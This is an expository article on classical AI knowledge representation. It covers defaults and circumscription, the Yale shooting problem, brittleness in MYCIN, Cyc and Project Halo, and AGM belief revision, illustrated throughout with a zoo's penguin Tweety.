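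The cautious policy can also lead to conclusions that are too strong. McCarthy discusses another of Reiter's examples, in which people normally live in the same city as their spouse and in the same city as their employer. One man's wife lives in Vancouver, and his employer is in Toronto. Under circumscription, it follows that he lives in one of those two cities. McCarthy finds this not entirely satisfactory, because someone known to live apart from either his wife or his employer is more likely than usual to live apart from both. The two defaults don't include this information, so the program rules out a third city without any evidence about one.

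### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott found a conflict that is much harder to see than the possible clash between the two rules about Nixon. They were testing a proposed solution to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. For example, a program given the fact that John has woken up cannot deduce that he is still awake after breakfast without a rule that eating breakfast does not put people to sleep. Covering every such case would take a very large number of rules, and McCarthy had proposed replacing them with a single default that facts stay true unless something is abnormal.

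In the story that Hanks and McDermott used, a person is alive, someone loads a gun, time passes, and someone shoots the person with the gun. They gave the program four rules:

1. At the start, the person is alive.
2. After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting leaves the person dead, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to "alive".
4. A fact that is true before an event is true after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

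No rule makes waiting abnormal, so one would expect the gun to stay loaded and the person to die. A program that works forwards in time reaches this result. It assumes that loading and waiting are normal, so the person is still alive and the gun is still loaded at the time of the shooting. Rule 3 then makes the shooting abnormal, and the person dies.

But the program can also begin at the end, by assuming that shooting is normal with respect to "alive". By rule 3, the gun then cannot have been loaded when the shot was fired. By rule 2, it was loaded just after the loading, so by rule 4, waiting must have been abnormal with respect to "loaded". Here the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, and the person survives.

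| | Intended story | Unintended story |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| Abnormal event | shooting, with respect to "alive" | waiting, with respect to "loaded" |

Each story contains one abnormality, the fewest possible, because either the person dies or the gun stops being loaded. Circumscription rules out a story only if another story's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. Neither story's abnormalities are a subset of the other's, so circumscription keeps both, and the program can conclude only that the person is alive or dead after the shot.

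Hanks and McDermott got the same result in Reiter's default logic, in McDermott's non-monotonic logic, and with a different way of representing time. They developed the work further in *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). The conflict comes from applying a single default at different moments, because assuming that one event is normal forces another to be abnormal. So a designer can find nothing wrong with any individual rule and still get much weaker conclusions than intended.

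Several repairs followed. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring stories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This selects the intended story, because the shooting comes after the wait. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that a designer could specify the order in which to minimise abnormalities, such as earliest first. Baker and Ginsberg (1989) argued in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it arose.

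Delaying changes is not always sensible, however. Hanks and McDermott note that if several years had passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. The rule also works badly for explaining past events. If a keeper shuts Rob's door on Monday and finds it open on Friday, a program that delays every change will infer that the door opened just before the keeper looked.

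Hanks and McDermott also objected more generally that the repairs require someone to work out which conclusions are right for a particular problem, and then find an ordering that produces them. People had hoped that one simple addition to logic, the same for every problem, would produce the conclusions that common sense expects. In their view, the ordering is the real theory of the reasoning, and expressing it in circumscription adds little. The simple Tweety derivation still works, but a designer can't assume that a default will behave as intended once it interacts with other rules, or even with itself.

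### Exceptions that nobody anticipated

A default lets the zoo write a rule without listing its exceptions. But to withdraw the conclusion that a particular bird flies, the program still has to derive that the bird does not fly, or at least that it is abnormal with respect to flying. It can derive this from a rule about the bird's category, such as "penguin", or from a direct report about the bird.

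On the day Tweety arrives, the zoo has neither, so the default applies to him as it does to Rob. He gets a roof, as he did under the strict rule.

The same happens if the zoo has the category "penguin" but nobody has entered that Tweety belongs to it. Circumscription can even turn missing information into a definite conclusion. In McCarthy's example, a program concludes that there are no ostriches because no entry mentions one.

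Marvin Minsky made birds a test case in his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He argued that logic, including non-monotonic logic, was unsuitable for common-sense knowledge because people can always think of more birds that do not fly, such as dead ones. In *A Bird Can Fly*, McCarthy agrees that nobody can list all the exceptions, and that some will be ones "no-one has ever heard of before". He answers that the program doesn't need a complete list. Suppose its knowledge base lists ostriches, penguins and dead birds as unable to fly, and someone adds only that Tom cannot fly. Under circumscription, Tom becomes another exception, although no entry gives a reason, and it still follows that Tweety, a canary, can fly. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give a smaller version in their teaching slides, with a bird called Chilly that doesn't fly.

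The default rule is an improvement over the strict one. The keeper's report that Tweety does not fly contradicted the strict rule, but it only blocks the default. This holds whether Tweety is a penguin, has a broken wing or is tied to a post, and the program does not have to represent any of these reasons.

But the report corrects only the conclusion about Tweety. The program will still conclude that a second penguin flies, and after ten such reports it will conclude the same about an eleventh. McCarthy says that circumscription does not weigh evidence and is meant for cases where the information permits a snap decision. A program that counted these reports would at least become less confident in the rule, but without a category for penguins it would also become less confident that new robins fly.

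McCarthy also describes a use of defaults that makes the informant responsible for mentioning exceptions. If he hires someone to build a cage for his bird and the builder leaves off the top, McCarthy can refuse to pay, even though he never said that the bird could fly. But if the builder puts a top on and McCarthy complains that the bird is a penguin, a judge will side with the builder, because McCarthy should have said so. Here "birds fly" is a convention about what people need to mention, and it would work even if most of the birds they talked about couldn't fly. The zoo can rely on this convention when a supplier knows that Tweety is flightless and has a way of telling the program, but not when the entry "Tweety is a bird" comes from a camera or from someone who has never seen Tweety.

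Defaults also don't help when the contradicted belief is a strict fact. If somebody entered "Rob flies" as a fact and a keeper reports that he doesn't, there is no default to block, and someone has to choose which entry to give up.

Somebody has to supply the knowledge in advance for the zoo to recognise a flightless bird before anyone builds the roof. In McCarthy's scheme, each additional kind of flightless bird requires two rules, one to turn off "birds fly" for that kind and one to state that it normally does not fly.

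## Whether more knowledge cures brittleness

A program with default rules will still put a roof on the cage of Tweety, a penguin, if nobody has told it about penguins. The obvious remedy is to give the program more knowledge, and the Cyc project has tried this on a very large scale since 1984. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, hoped that a program with enough general knowledge would stop being brittle.

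A system is brittle if its answers go from correct to badly wrong just outside the cases its designers had in mind. Brittleness differs from incompleteness, where the system has no answer, and from inconsistency, where it has contradictory answers. The zoo's program is incomplete about what Rob eats because nobody has entered anything about food. It was brittle when it recommended a roof for a penguin just as it did for Rob, and it became inconsistent when the keeper added that Tweety does not fly.

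The closed-world assumption can make an incomplete knowledge base brittle, because the system answers "no" where it would otherwise give no answer. But inconsistency can be harmless in practice. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* (Menzies, 1996) describes a study that found numerous logical anomalies in five expert systems in everyday use. The systems still worked, apparently because day-to-day use never reached the faulty rules.

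### MYCIN and the cholera patient

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) calls expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't detect their own limitations. Its main example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Doctors entered the patient's name, sex and age, then details of suspected bacteria, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results, and MYCIN recommended a course of antibiotics. On its intended task, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

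If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy writes that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

MYCIN had terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death, so it could not express the possibility that a patient might die before a treatment worked. It also recorded facts about only one patient at a time and could not compare two patients.

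Another gap in MYCIN's knowledge was much safer. Researchers identified the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and when a user entered a new bacterium, the program returned "unrecognized response". A doctor who sees that message knows to look elsewhere. The cholera gap was more dangerous because MYCIN recognised the bacterium and recommended a drug that would kill it.

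A single extra rule about cholera would fix this case, just as a rule about penguins would fix Tweety's, but McCarthy wanted knowledge that would help with cases nobody had listed. He also thought that rules like MYCIN's store facts in the wrong form, because each rule ties a fact to one procedure. McCarthy points out that people use the same fact in many ways. For example, they can use the fact that colliding objects often make a noise to make a noise, avoid making one, or predict that the dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. *The problem statement of Cyc* gives a similar example about a teaching program called ZOOKEEPER, which has rules about animals but can't determine whether an animal touches the ground while it flies, or where its eggs are before it lays them.

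But general knowledge would not have been enough for the cholera patient. A program might contain the general principle that a treatment for any disease is useless if the patient dies before it works. To apply this principle here, the program would also need medical knowledge of how quickly cholera kills. With the principle, it could at least identify that this fact was missing and ask the doctor for it before recommending anything.

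### Something to fall back on

McCarthy's complaint appears on the first page of the proposal for Cyc. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argue in *CYC* that people fall back on more general knowledge when their expert knowledge fails, while expert programs have nothing to fall back on. This general knowledge includes what is in an encyclopaedia and what its writers assume readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. People also draw analogies from everything they know about unrelated subjects. Lenat and his colleagues at MCC, a research company in Austin, Texas, planned to spend ten years putting all this into one knowledge base.

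An analogy between medicine and warfare illustrates how Cyc could help extend its own knowledge. Suppose Cyc has a mapping in which bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers, infection to invasion, and drugs to weapons. If it has a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no similar medical rule, it could suggest creating one and make most of the substitutions itself. The engineers expected entering knowledge to get easier as Cyc grew, because they could add a new item by copying a similar one and editing the differences.

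The 1985 paper also shows how much work a simple sentence could take. "Grebes have small wings" could mean that the birds' wings are short in absolute length, short for an aquatic bird, or short relative to the grebe's body. Lenat and his colleagues found six possible meanings and gave each its own kind of entry. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are smaller relative to its body than those of other aquatic birds.

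Knowledge like this could help the zoo. If the program had a general rule about how large a bird's wings must be to lift its weight, it could work out from Tweety's measurements that he can't fly, even without the category "penguin". But somebody would have to enter his measurements, since general facts about flight apply to Tweety and Rob alike.

Falling back on general knowledge also doesn't help when a specific rule applies but gives the wrong answer. Lenat and his colleagues describe people turning to general knowledge when their specific knowledge fails to apply, but MYCIN's rules did apply to the cholera patient, and "every bird flies" did apply to Tweety. A program that consults general knowledge only when it has no specific rule has fewer gaps, but it will still give these wrong answers. To prevent them, it would have to check its specific conclusions against its general knowledge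 even when nothing seems wrong, and decide which to trust when they disagree.

### What Cyc became

Lenat continued to argue that language could not be understood without this kind of knowledge. Lenat (1995) gives the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", where "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. He said that statistics about words could not resolve such ambiguities. This was a reasonable judgement of the statistical methods of the time, but modern language models, which learn mostly from text, usually interpret such sentences correctly.

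Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited the Cyc project in 1994 with a list of questions. According to *CYC: Building HAL*, he found Cyc impressive as an experiment, but somewhat unstable and not ready for anything beyond a narrow range of tasks. He apparently never got to ask his questions. A second indirect account, the mailing-list message *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, describes some of the gaps he found. The knowledge base recorded that bread is food, but not that bread isn't a drink, or that food and drink are normally different. It also had no connection between hunger and starvation.

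These gaps show that Cyc was very incomplete after ten years' work, but not how brittle it was, because a program that can't determine whether bread is a drink may simply report that it has no answer. According to the same message, Cyc was very good at finding inconsistencies and connecting separate databases when its concepts covered the subject.

The work continued at Cycorp, the company Lenat founded at the end of 1994. Its engineers wrote the entries in a formal language and divided them into separate contexts, so that an assumption could hold in one without holding everywhere. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) reports that Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat had expected Cyc to start learning by itself once it had enough knowledge, and Liu considers the project a failure because this never happened.

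Cycorp's own assessment was very different. Its *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) claims that Cyc avoids three weaknesses of machine learning: finding correlations rather than causes, needing large amounts of data, and being unable to explain its results. Lenat had already spoken of the "doneness" of Cyc in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016).

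The reported applications were more specialised than these claims suggest. MIT Technology Review describes one at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could search for suitable patients for clinical studies by typing requests in ordinary English. The program was also meant to show the reasoning behind each choice. But the developers first had to add new information to Cyc's knowledge base and build a new interface. This could be a useful product, but it doesn't show whether Cyc's general knowledge would help with a case the developers had not prepared for.

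### Three teams sit a chemistry exam

Project Halo came closer to a controlled test. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams to encode the same 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. After four months, their systems took an exam that none of the teams had seen. Two of the teams were from Cycorp and Ontoprise, and SRI International led the third, which included researchers from Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin.

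The exam followed the style of the American Advanced Placement (AP) tests, which let school pupils earn college credit. It had 100 questions, many with several parts, and three chemistry professors marked both the answers and the explanations. Each team had two weeks to translate the questions into its own formal language, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor left out information. People therefore interpreted the questions for the systems, which is one of the steps where a program without common sense might be expected to fail.

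Most of the markers gave the systems more than 40% for correctness, which corresponds to an AP score of 3 out of 5, close to the human average of 2.82. UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* notes that a 3 is enough for credit at some leading universities, and that all three markers ranked the SRI team's system first. The systems did better than Vulcan had expected.

Cycorp's result is the most relevant to Lenat's argument. Its knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than those of the other teams, but Cycorp finished slightly behind them overall and could not show any measurable benefit from the extra knowledge. The organisers had designed one section to go somewhat beyond the syllabus and require a little common sense, and they were surprised that Cycorp did not do better on it. The SRI team clearly won that section.

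This is weak evidence against the idea that general knowledge cures brittleness, because the teams differed in other ways. The SRI team had four chemists working on its knowledge base, whereas Cycorp relied on its own engineers. Cycorp also lost marks on the multiple-choice section, where its system sometimes answered with several letters. It scored just over 50% there, while the others scored about 70%, but it did slightly better than they did on the section that was mostly calculations. A cleaner test would be to give one system the same exam with and without its general knowledge.

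### Why the systems lost marks

Before the exam, the Halo researchers listed ways such systems fail, and afterwards they tried to assign every lost mark to one of them. Poor modelling was common in all three systems. The engineers had encoded something incorrectly, left out a background assumption, or represented the chemistry at the wrong level of abstraction. The systems also lost many marks for their explanations, some of which, in Cycorp's case, ran to more than 16 pages.

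In other cases, the system had the knowledge but no way to use it. One question was about the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it. All three systems contained enough information to answer, but none had a method for comparing the two.

The systems also all failed on a question about phenol, a very weak acid. It asked for the pH of an extremely dilute solution, whether the value was acceptable, and what might explain it if not. The pH of pure water is 7, and an acid should bring it down. A common shortcut estimates the concentration of hydrogen ions by multiplying the acid's equilibrium constant by its concentration and taking the square root:

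√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸.

This gives a pH of about 7.4, so adding an acid would appear to make the water alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions from the water itself. They hardly matter in most acid solutions, but here they are the majority. Including them gives a pH just under 7.

A student can notice that a pH of 7.4 is absurd for an acid and look for the assumption that failed. UT-Austin identifies the systems' inability to reflect on their reasoning after solving a problem as one of their most intriguing shortcomings. More formulas of the same kind would not fix this. The system also needs information about when its formulas stop working, and a way to check its answers against its stored knowledge about acids.

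Ontoprise's results depended heavily on knowing what people would ask. Its engineers first encoded the textbook without looking at Vulcan's 50 sample questions, and the system could handle about 30% of them. They then revised the knowledge base until it could handle about 70%. The first version was based on the same textbook but did not represent its contents in a way that suited the questions.

The work was also expensive. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* puts the cost at $10,000 per page, which comes to about $700,000 for 70 pages. The next stage was meant to reduce the need for specialist engineers. *Project Halo Update* describes AURA, a system that lets experts in physics, chemistry and biology write the knowledge base themselves.

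### Knowledge that changes when people use it

Some critics of expert systems would have expected Ontoprise's difficulty. Supporters of situated cognition argue that knowledge depends mostly on context, so descriptions written in advance matter less than what people develop by working on the problem at hand. If they are right, a store of general knowledge, however large, will need substantial revision for each new use.

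In one study that Menzies reviews, geologists built models of the same subject, then assessed each other's models and, twelve weeks later, their own. One geologist understood only three-fifths of her own model and agreed with 8.3% of a colleague's.

The Australian medical system Garvan ES-1 is a more direct test, because it interpreted results from laboratory equipment that did not change, so its rules should eventually have stabilised. Instead, its maintainers kept finding major mistakes and important additions for years, and rules that had started simple became long and confusing. Menzies points out that the system went out of use before anyone could tell whether its growth was levelling off.

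However, some evidence suggests that knowledge from one context can be useful in another. Developers who used a toolkit of 13 reusable problem-solving methods built nine applications in 1 to 17 days each, compared with 63 to 250 days without it. But Menzies notes that the study had poor control over what the developers produced, so the two sets of applications may not have been comparable. He accepts that written knowledge needs constant revision, but rejects the further conclusion that AI should abandon symbols.

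Menzies complained in 1996 that the field had very few well-controlled experiments. MYCIN and Garvan ES-1 became well known partly because people studied and wrote about them, so they may not be typical of expert systems. But they show that a symbolic program can perform very well in a narrow field. MYCIN matched the specialists, and the Halo systems reached a respectable exam score after four months. There is much less evidence that adding general knowledge would let such programs perform as well on unfamiliar cases.

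### The case for explicit knowledge today

People who argue for explicit knowledge today mostly want to combine it with neural networks. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, accept that experts alone are unlikely to supply the knowledge a system needs to handle images and sound. Even a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns, and nobody could write rules that pick out the ones showing a penguin. Belle and Marcus also acknowledge that formal knowledge is almost always incomplete and that few rules are true without exception.

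Belle and Marcus would keep explicit knowledge because of the weaknesses they see in neural networks. Networks need a lot of data, do badly in environments unlike those they trained on, and may produce answers that break a known rule. A symbolic component lets an expert add a rule directly. A language model can also pass a question, such as the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, to the program Wolfram Alpha, which looks up the answer. Belle and Marcus also think that ideas from Cyc could help make generative models trustworthy.

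Much of the evidence cited to show that language models reason unreliably comes from studies published between 2022 and 2025, so it may not apply to the latest models. The best examples cited of success in combining language models with formal reasoning are Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, which solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In those problems, the formal language can express everything that determines whether a proof is correct. A zoo has no guarantee that its formal rules cover every relevant fact about its animals. If it connected a network that recognises penguins in photographs to the strict rule that every bird flies, the system would still conclude that Tweety, a penguin, needs a roof over its enclosure.

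## Deciding which beliefs to give up

Suppose the zoo still has its four original entries, including the strict rule that every bird flies, when the keeper reports that Tweety does not. At least one old entry has to go. AGM is the standard theory of this choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alchourrón and Makinson, who helped develop it, had earlier studied changes in legal codes. A legislature has much the same problem when it repeals a law that other laws imply.

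Gärdenfors distinguishes two approaches to the problem. One is to construct a method that produces the new beliefs, and the other is to state postulates, which are conditions any reasonable method should meet. AGM does both, and its main theorems connect the two.

### Culprit sets

To accept the keeper's report, the zoo has to stop deriving "Tweety flies". That conclusion follows from "Tweety is a bird" and "every bird flies" together, but from neither alone, so removing either entry blocks it. These two entries form a culprit set, a minimal group of explicit beliefs that together imply the unwanted conclusion. The derivation doesn't use the other two entries, "Rob is a bird" and the rule about enclosures, so they can stay.

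Before the report, the zoo held six simple statements, three about each of its two birds: that it is a bird, that it flies and that it needs a roofed enclosure. How many of the six the zoo loses depends on which beliefs it removes.

| Entry removed | Tweety afterwards | Rob afterwards | Statements lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tweety is a bird" | does not fly, is not a bird | is a bird, flies, needs a roof | 3 |
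| "Every bird flies" | is a bird, does not fly | is a bird | 4 |
| Both | does not fly | is a bird | 5 |

If the zoo removes only "Tweety is a bird", it still believes that every bird flies, so it wrongly concludes from the report that Tweety is not a bird. If it removes the rule instead, all its remaining beliefs are true.

Removing either the rule or "Tweety is a bird" deletes one entry from the zoo's knowledge base, so counting entries doesn't settle the choice. Counting lost conclusions favours removing "Tweety is a bird", which is the wrong choice, and does so more strongly as the zoo grows. With a hundred other birds, the zoo would lose 202 simple statements by removing the rule, but still only three by removing "Tweety is a bird".

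Yet that choice would be right if Tweety were a tortoise that somebody had entered as a bird by mistake. The entries and the keeper's report would be the same, so no method that looks only at these sentences can get both cases right. If the zoo removes both entries, it believes nothing false in either case, but it also gives up a true belief in each.

When a conclusion has several culprit sets, the zoo has to remove at least one entry from each. Suppose someone had entered "Rob flies" separately, and a keeper then reported that Rob does not fly. Deleting the rule wouldn't be enough, because the entry "Rob flies" is a culprit set by itself.

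### Choosing among the largest consistent remainders

AGM was originally a theory of belief sets, which contain all their logical consequences. In a belief set, "Rob flies" has the same status as the rule the zoo derived it from, so the zoo could give up the rule and keep "Rob flies". With a belief base, the zoo would lose "Rob flies" along with the rule unless "Rob flies" had its own entry.

Keeping the belief gives the right answer for Rob. But if the zoo also had a kiwi, the same approach could keep the false belief that the kiwi flies, since both beliefs came from the discarded rule.

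AGM contraction starts with the remainders of a belief set. A remainder is a subset that does not imply the unwanted sentence, but would if any one of the removed beliefs were restored. Keeping a single remainder gives up as little as possible, but it has a strange result when the zoo then adds the keeper's report.

Take a question on which the zoo has no view, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Because the old belief set contains "Tweety flies", it also contains these two consequences:

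- Tweety flies or it will rain tomorrow.
- Tweety flies or it will not rain tomorrow.

"Tweety flies or it will rain tomorrow" and "Tweety flies or it will not rain tomorrow" together imply that Tweety flies, so no remainder contains both. But every remainder contains one of them, because it is as large as possible. Suppose the zoo keeps a remainder with the first sentence. Once the zoo adds "Tweety does not fly", its beliefs imply that it will rain tomorrow. The same argument works for any other question, so after the keeper's report, the zoo's knowledge base implies an answer to every question that its language can express.

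The opposite policy, keeping only the beliefs common to all the remainders, loses too much. "If Rob is a bird, then Tweety flies" follows from "Tweety flies", and some remainders contain it. Those remainders have to leave out "Rob is a bird", because the two together imply that Tweety flies, so the policy drops "Rob is a bird". Adding the report then leaves the zoo with only the report and what follows from it.

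AGM's solution, partial meet contraction, is in between. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the zoo keeps the beliefs they all share. The method also works for a belief base, where it is much easier to follow. The zoo's four entries have two remainders, one without "Tweety is a bird" and one without the rule. The selection function can choose either or both, which gives the three rows of the table.

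### The AGM postulates

Write *K* + *a* for expanding the belief set *K* by a sentence *a*, *K* − *a* for contracting it, and *K* ∗ *a* for revising it. The Levi identity, named after Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of the other two:

*K* ∗ *a* = (*K* − ¬*a*) + *a*.

For the zoo, *a* is "Tweety does not fly". The zoo first gives up "Tweety flies", along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it, and then adds the report. The order matters with a belief set, because adding the report first would produce the inconsistent belief set, which doesn't preserve any record of what the zoo believed before. With a base, the zoo can also add the report first and contract afterwards.

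Revision has six basic postulates:

| Postulate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ *a* = Cn(*K* ∗ *a*) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | *a* ∈ *K* ∗ *a* | The result contains the new information. |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ *a* ⊆ *K* + *a* | The result contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new information together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬*a* ∉ *K*, then *K* ∗ *a* = *K* + *a* | If the new information contradicts nothing, the zoo simply adds it. |
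| Consistency | If *a* is consistent, so is *K* ∗ *a* | The result contains no contradiction unless the new information contradicts itself. |
| Extensionality | If *a* ↔ *b* ∈ Cn(∅), then *K* ∗ *a* = *K* ∗ *b* | Two logically equivalent pieces of information have the same effect. |

Two supplementary postulates deal with two pieces of information, *a* and *b*. The first is *K* ∗ (*a* ∧ *b*) ⊆ (*K* ∗ *a*) + *b*. The second is (*K* ∗ *a*) + *b* ⊆ *K* ∗ (*a* ∧ *b*), provided ¬*b* is not in *K* ∗ *a*. Together they mean that if *b* is compatible with *K* ∗ *a*, the zoo ends up with the same beliefs whether it revises by both at once or revises by *a* and then adds *b*.

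The basic postulates give little help in choosing between Tweety and the rule. Vacuity applies only if the new information is consistent with the old beliefs. If it isn't, *K* + *a* contains every sentence, so inclusion rules nothing out. The other basic postulates require the result to be closed and consistent, to contain the new information and not to depend on its wording, but they don't require the zoo to keep any particular old belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a program can satisfy the postulates even if it discards all its old beliefs whenever something contradicts them. Given the new information about Tweety, such a program would also delete its beliefs about Rob and the enclosures.

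Rohit Parikh and others have added postulates that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information. They divide the language into parts with no vocabulary in common, so a report about Tweety could not affect beliefs about the zoo's opening hours. But "Tweety is a bird" and "every bird flies" share the word "bird", so these postulates don't help to choose between them.

AGM's central theorem is that the methods satisfying the six basic postulates are exactly the partial meet methods. The postulates therefore define a family of methods, one for each way of choosing remainders.

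### Entrenchment

The usual source of the choice is entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly one gives them up. Gärdenfors and Makinson require any such ranking to meet five conditions:

- If *r* ranks at least as high as *q*, and *q* at least as high as *p*, then *r* ranks at least as high as *p*.
- If *p* implies *q*, then *q* ranks at least as high as *p*, because one cannot give up *q* and keep *p*.
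- "*p* and *q*" ranks at least as high as one of its two parts, because giving up either part is enough to give up the whole.
- If the belief set is consistent, the sentences outside it are the ones that rank lowest.
- Only logical truths rank highest.

Gärdenfors reports a simple test for revision, due to Hans Rott. The revised beliefs are everything that follows from the new information together with the old beliefs that rank strictly above the one the new information contradicts.

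This test always removes at least one culprit. The two culprits together imply "Tweety flies", so their conjunction cannot rank above it. The conjunction ranks at least as high as one of the culprits, so that culprit cannot rank above "Tweety flies" either, and it fails the test.

Suppose the zoo gives rank 3 to the two entries about which animals are birds, rank 2 to the enclosure rule and rank 1 to "every bird flies". A derived belief takes the rank of the lowest-ranked entry needed to derive it, so "Tweety flies" and "Rob flies" both have rank 1. The zoo keeps the entries with ranks 2 and 3, gives up "every bird flies", and loses "Rob flies" with it. If a keeper has watched Rob fly, the zoo can give "Rob flies" rank 3 and keep it.

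A single ranking determines every possible contraction of the belief set, which makes it very useful. It is also demanding, because the conditions imply that any two beliefs are comparable. The zoo has to decide whether it would rather give up the enclosure rule or the belief that Rob is a bird, even if no report ever brings the two into conflict.

A program also needs some way to get the ranking. Gärdenfors originally proposed giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, which generally means keeping natural laws and giving up single facts. This is sensible when one strange reading conflicts with a well-tested law of physics. At the zoo, however, it would favour "every bird flies" over "Tweety is a bird", and the program would conclude that Tweety is not a bird. A person who can see Tweety's beak and feathers would rank the two beliefs the other way. According to Almeida and Casals,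 one of the main obstacles to using AGM in practice is that it requires a ranking or a selection function but offers little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts.

### Giving up a belief and taking it back

AGM also has postulates for contraction. The most disputed is recovery:

*K* ⊆ (*K* − *a*) + *a*.

Under recovery, anyone who gives up a belief and then accepts it again gets back everything they believed before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. You read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells you that the book is a novel, so you no longer believe that she had any children. Then you learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under recovery, you must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter.

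This happens because "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" follows from "Cleopatra had a son", so it was in your old belief set. A contraction that satisfies recovery has to keep it, although your only evidence for it was the novel. A belief base avoids the problem. If its entries are "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter", you have to remove both to give up "Cleopatra had a child", and neither comes back when you later add "Cleopatra had a child".

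Sometimes a deleted belief should come back. Suppose a keeper says he saw a bird in Tweety's cage that couldn't fly, so the zoo contracts by "Tweety flies" and deletes the rule that every bird flies. Then it turns out that he was looking into the wrong cage. Adding "Tweety flies" again restores the rule in a belief set that satisfies recovery, but not in a belief base. Whether a belief should return depends on why the zoo gave it up, which neither a belief set nor a belief base records.

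Replacing recovery has proved difficult. Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied a contraction that keeps only the beliefs ranked strictly above the one to be removed. It doesn't satisfy recovery, but it links unrelated beliefs. Suppose someone believes that their car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. With this method, giving up the belief about the car would also remove the one about Shakespeare, or the reverse, or both.

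The dispute over recovery matters much less for revision, because contractions with and without recovery can lead to the same revision through the Levi identity. Rott proved this for the two methods based on entrenchment.

### Refusing new information

The success postulate requires the zoo's program to accept the keeper's report even if he was looking into the wrong cage. Several later theories drop this requirement. In semi-revision, the program adds the report to its base and then restores consistency by removing whatever has the lowest priority. The culprit set for this contradiction contains "Tweety is a bird", "every bird flies" and the report itself, so the program may discard the report. In selective revision, the program can accept part of a report and reject the rest.

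Makinson proposed protecting a core of beliefs and rejecting any information that contradicts them. This can make mistakes in the core permanent. If a zoo's knowledge base had "every bird flies" and its list of birds in the core, it would reject every report that a bird on the list can't fly, so no keeper could correct the mistake.

One way to defend AGM is to treat acceptance as a separate decision. The program first decides whether to accept a report and revises its beliefs only if it does, so the success postulate applies only to information already accepted. This answers the objection to the postulate, but the program still needs a way to assess the reliability of its sources.

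### Repeated revision

The eight postulates cover a single revision of one belief set. The zoo's ranking ranks only the beliefs it held before the report. AGM doesn't supply a new ranking for the beliefs it holds afterwards, so the zoo has no basis for choosing which to give up when another report contradicts them.

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates in 1997. They are easiest to understand in terms of possible situations ranked by plausibility. The zoo believes whatever is true in all the most plausible situations. When it revises by *a*, it comes to believe whatever is true in all the most plausible situations where *a* is true. Adam Grove had already proved that this method is equivalent to using entrenchment.

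Darwiche and Pearl's idea is that learning *a* can change how the situations where *a* is true compare with those where it is false, but it should not change the order within either group. Their postulates are:

- If *b* implies *a*, then (*K* ∗ *a*) ∗ *b* = *K* ∗ *b*. A more specific report makes the earlier, vaguer one redundant.
- If *b* implies ¬*a*, then (*K* ∗ *a*) ∗ *b* = *K* ∗ *b*. If a later report contradicts the earlier one, the earlier one leaves no trace.
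- If *K* ∗ *b* contains *a*, then so does (*K* ∗ *a*) ∗ *b*. Learning *a* first cannot cost the zoo a belief in *a* that it would have had after learning *b* alone.
- If *K* ∗ *b* does not contain ¬*a*, then neither does (*K* ∗ *a*) ∗ *b*. Learning *a* first cannot make the zoo reject *a* if it would not have rejected it after learning *b* alone.

The postulate about contradictory reports is open to doubt. Suppose a keeper reports that Tweety does not fly and that Rob has hurt his wing, and the zoo enters this as one sentence. An hour later, the keeper says that Tweety does fly. This contradicts the earlier sentence, so the zoo must act as if it had never received that sentence, and it loses the information about Rob's wing. If the zoo had entered the two observations separately, the four postulates would allow it to keep that information but would not require it to.

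Darwiche and Pearl's postulates also do not specify how far the two groups of situations should move relative to each other. There are many proposals, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opinions on them differ widely.

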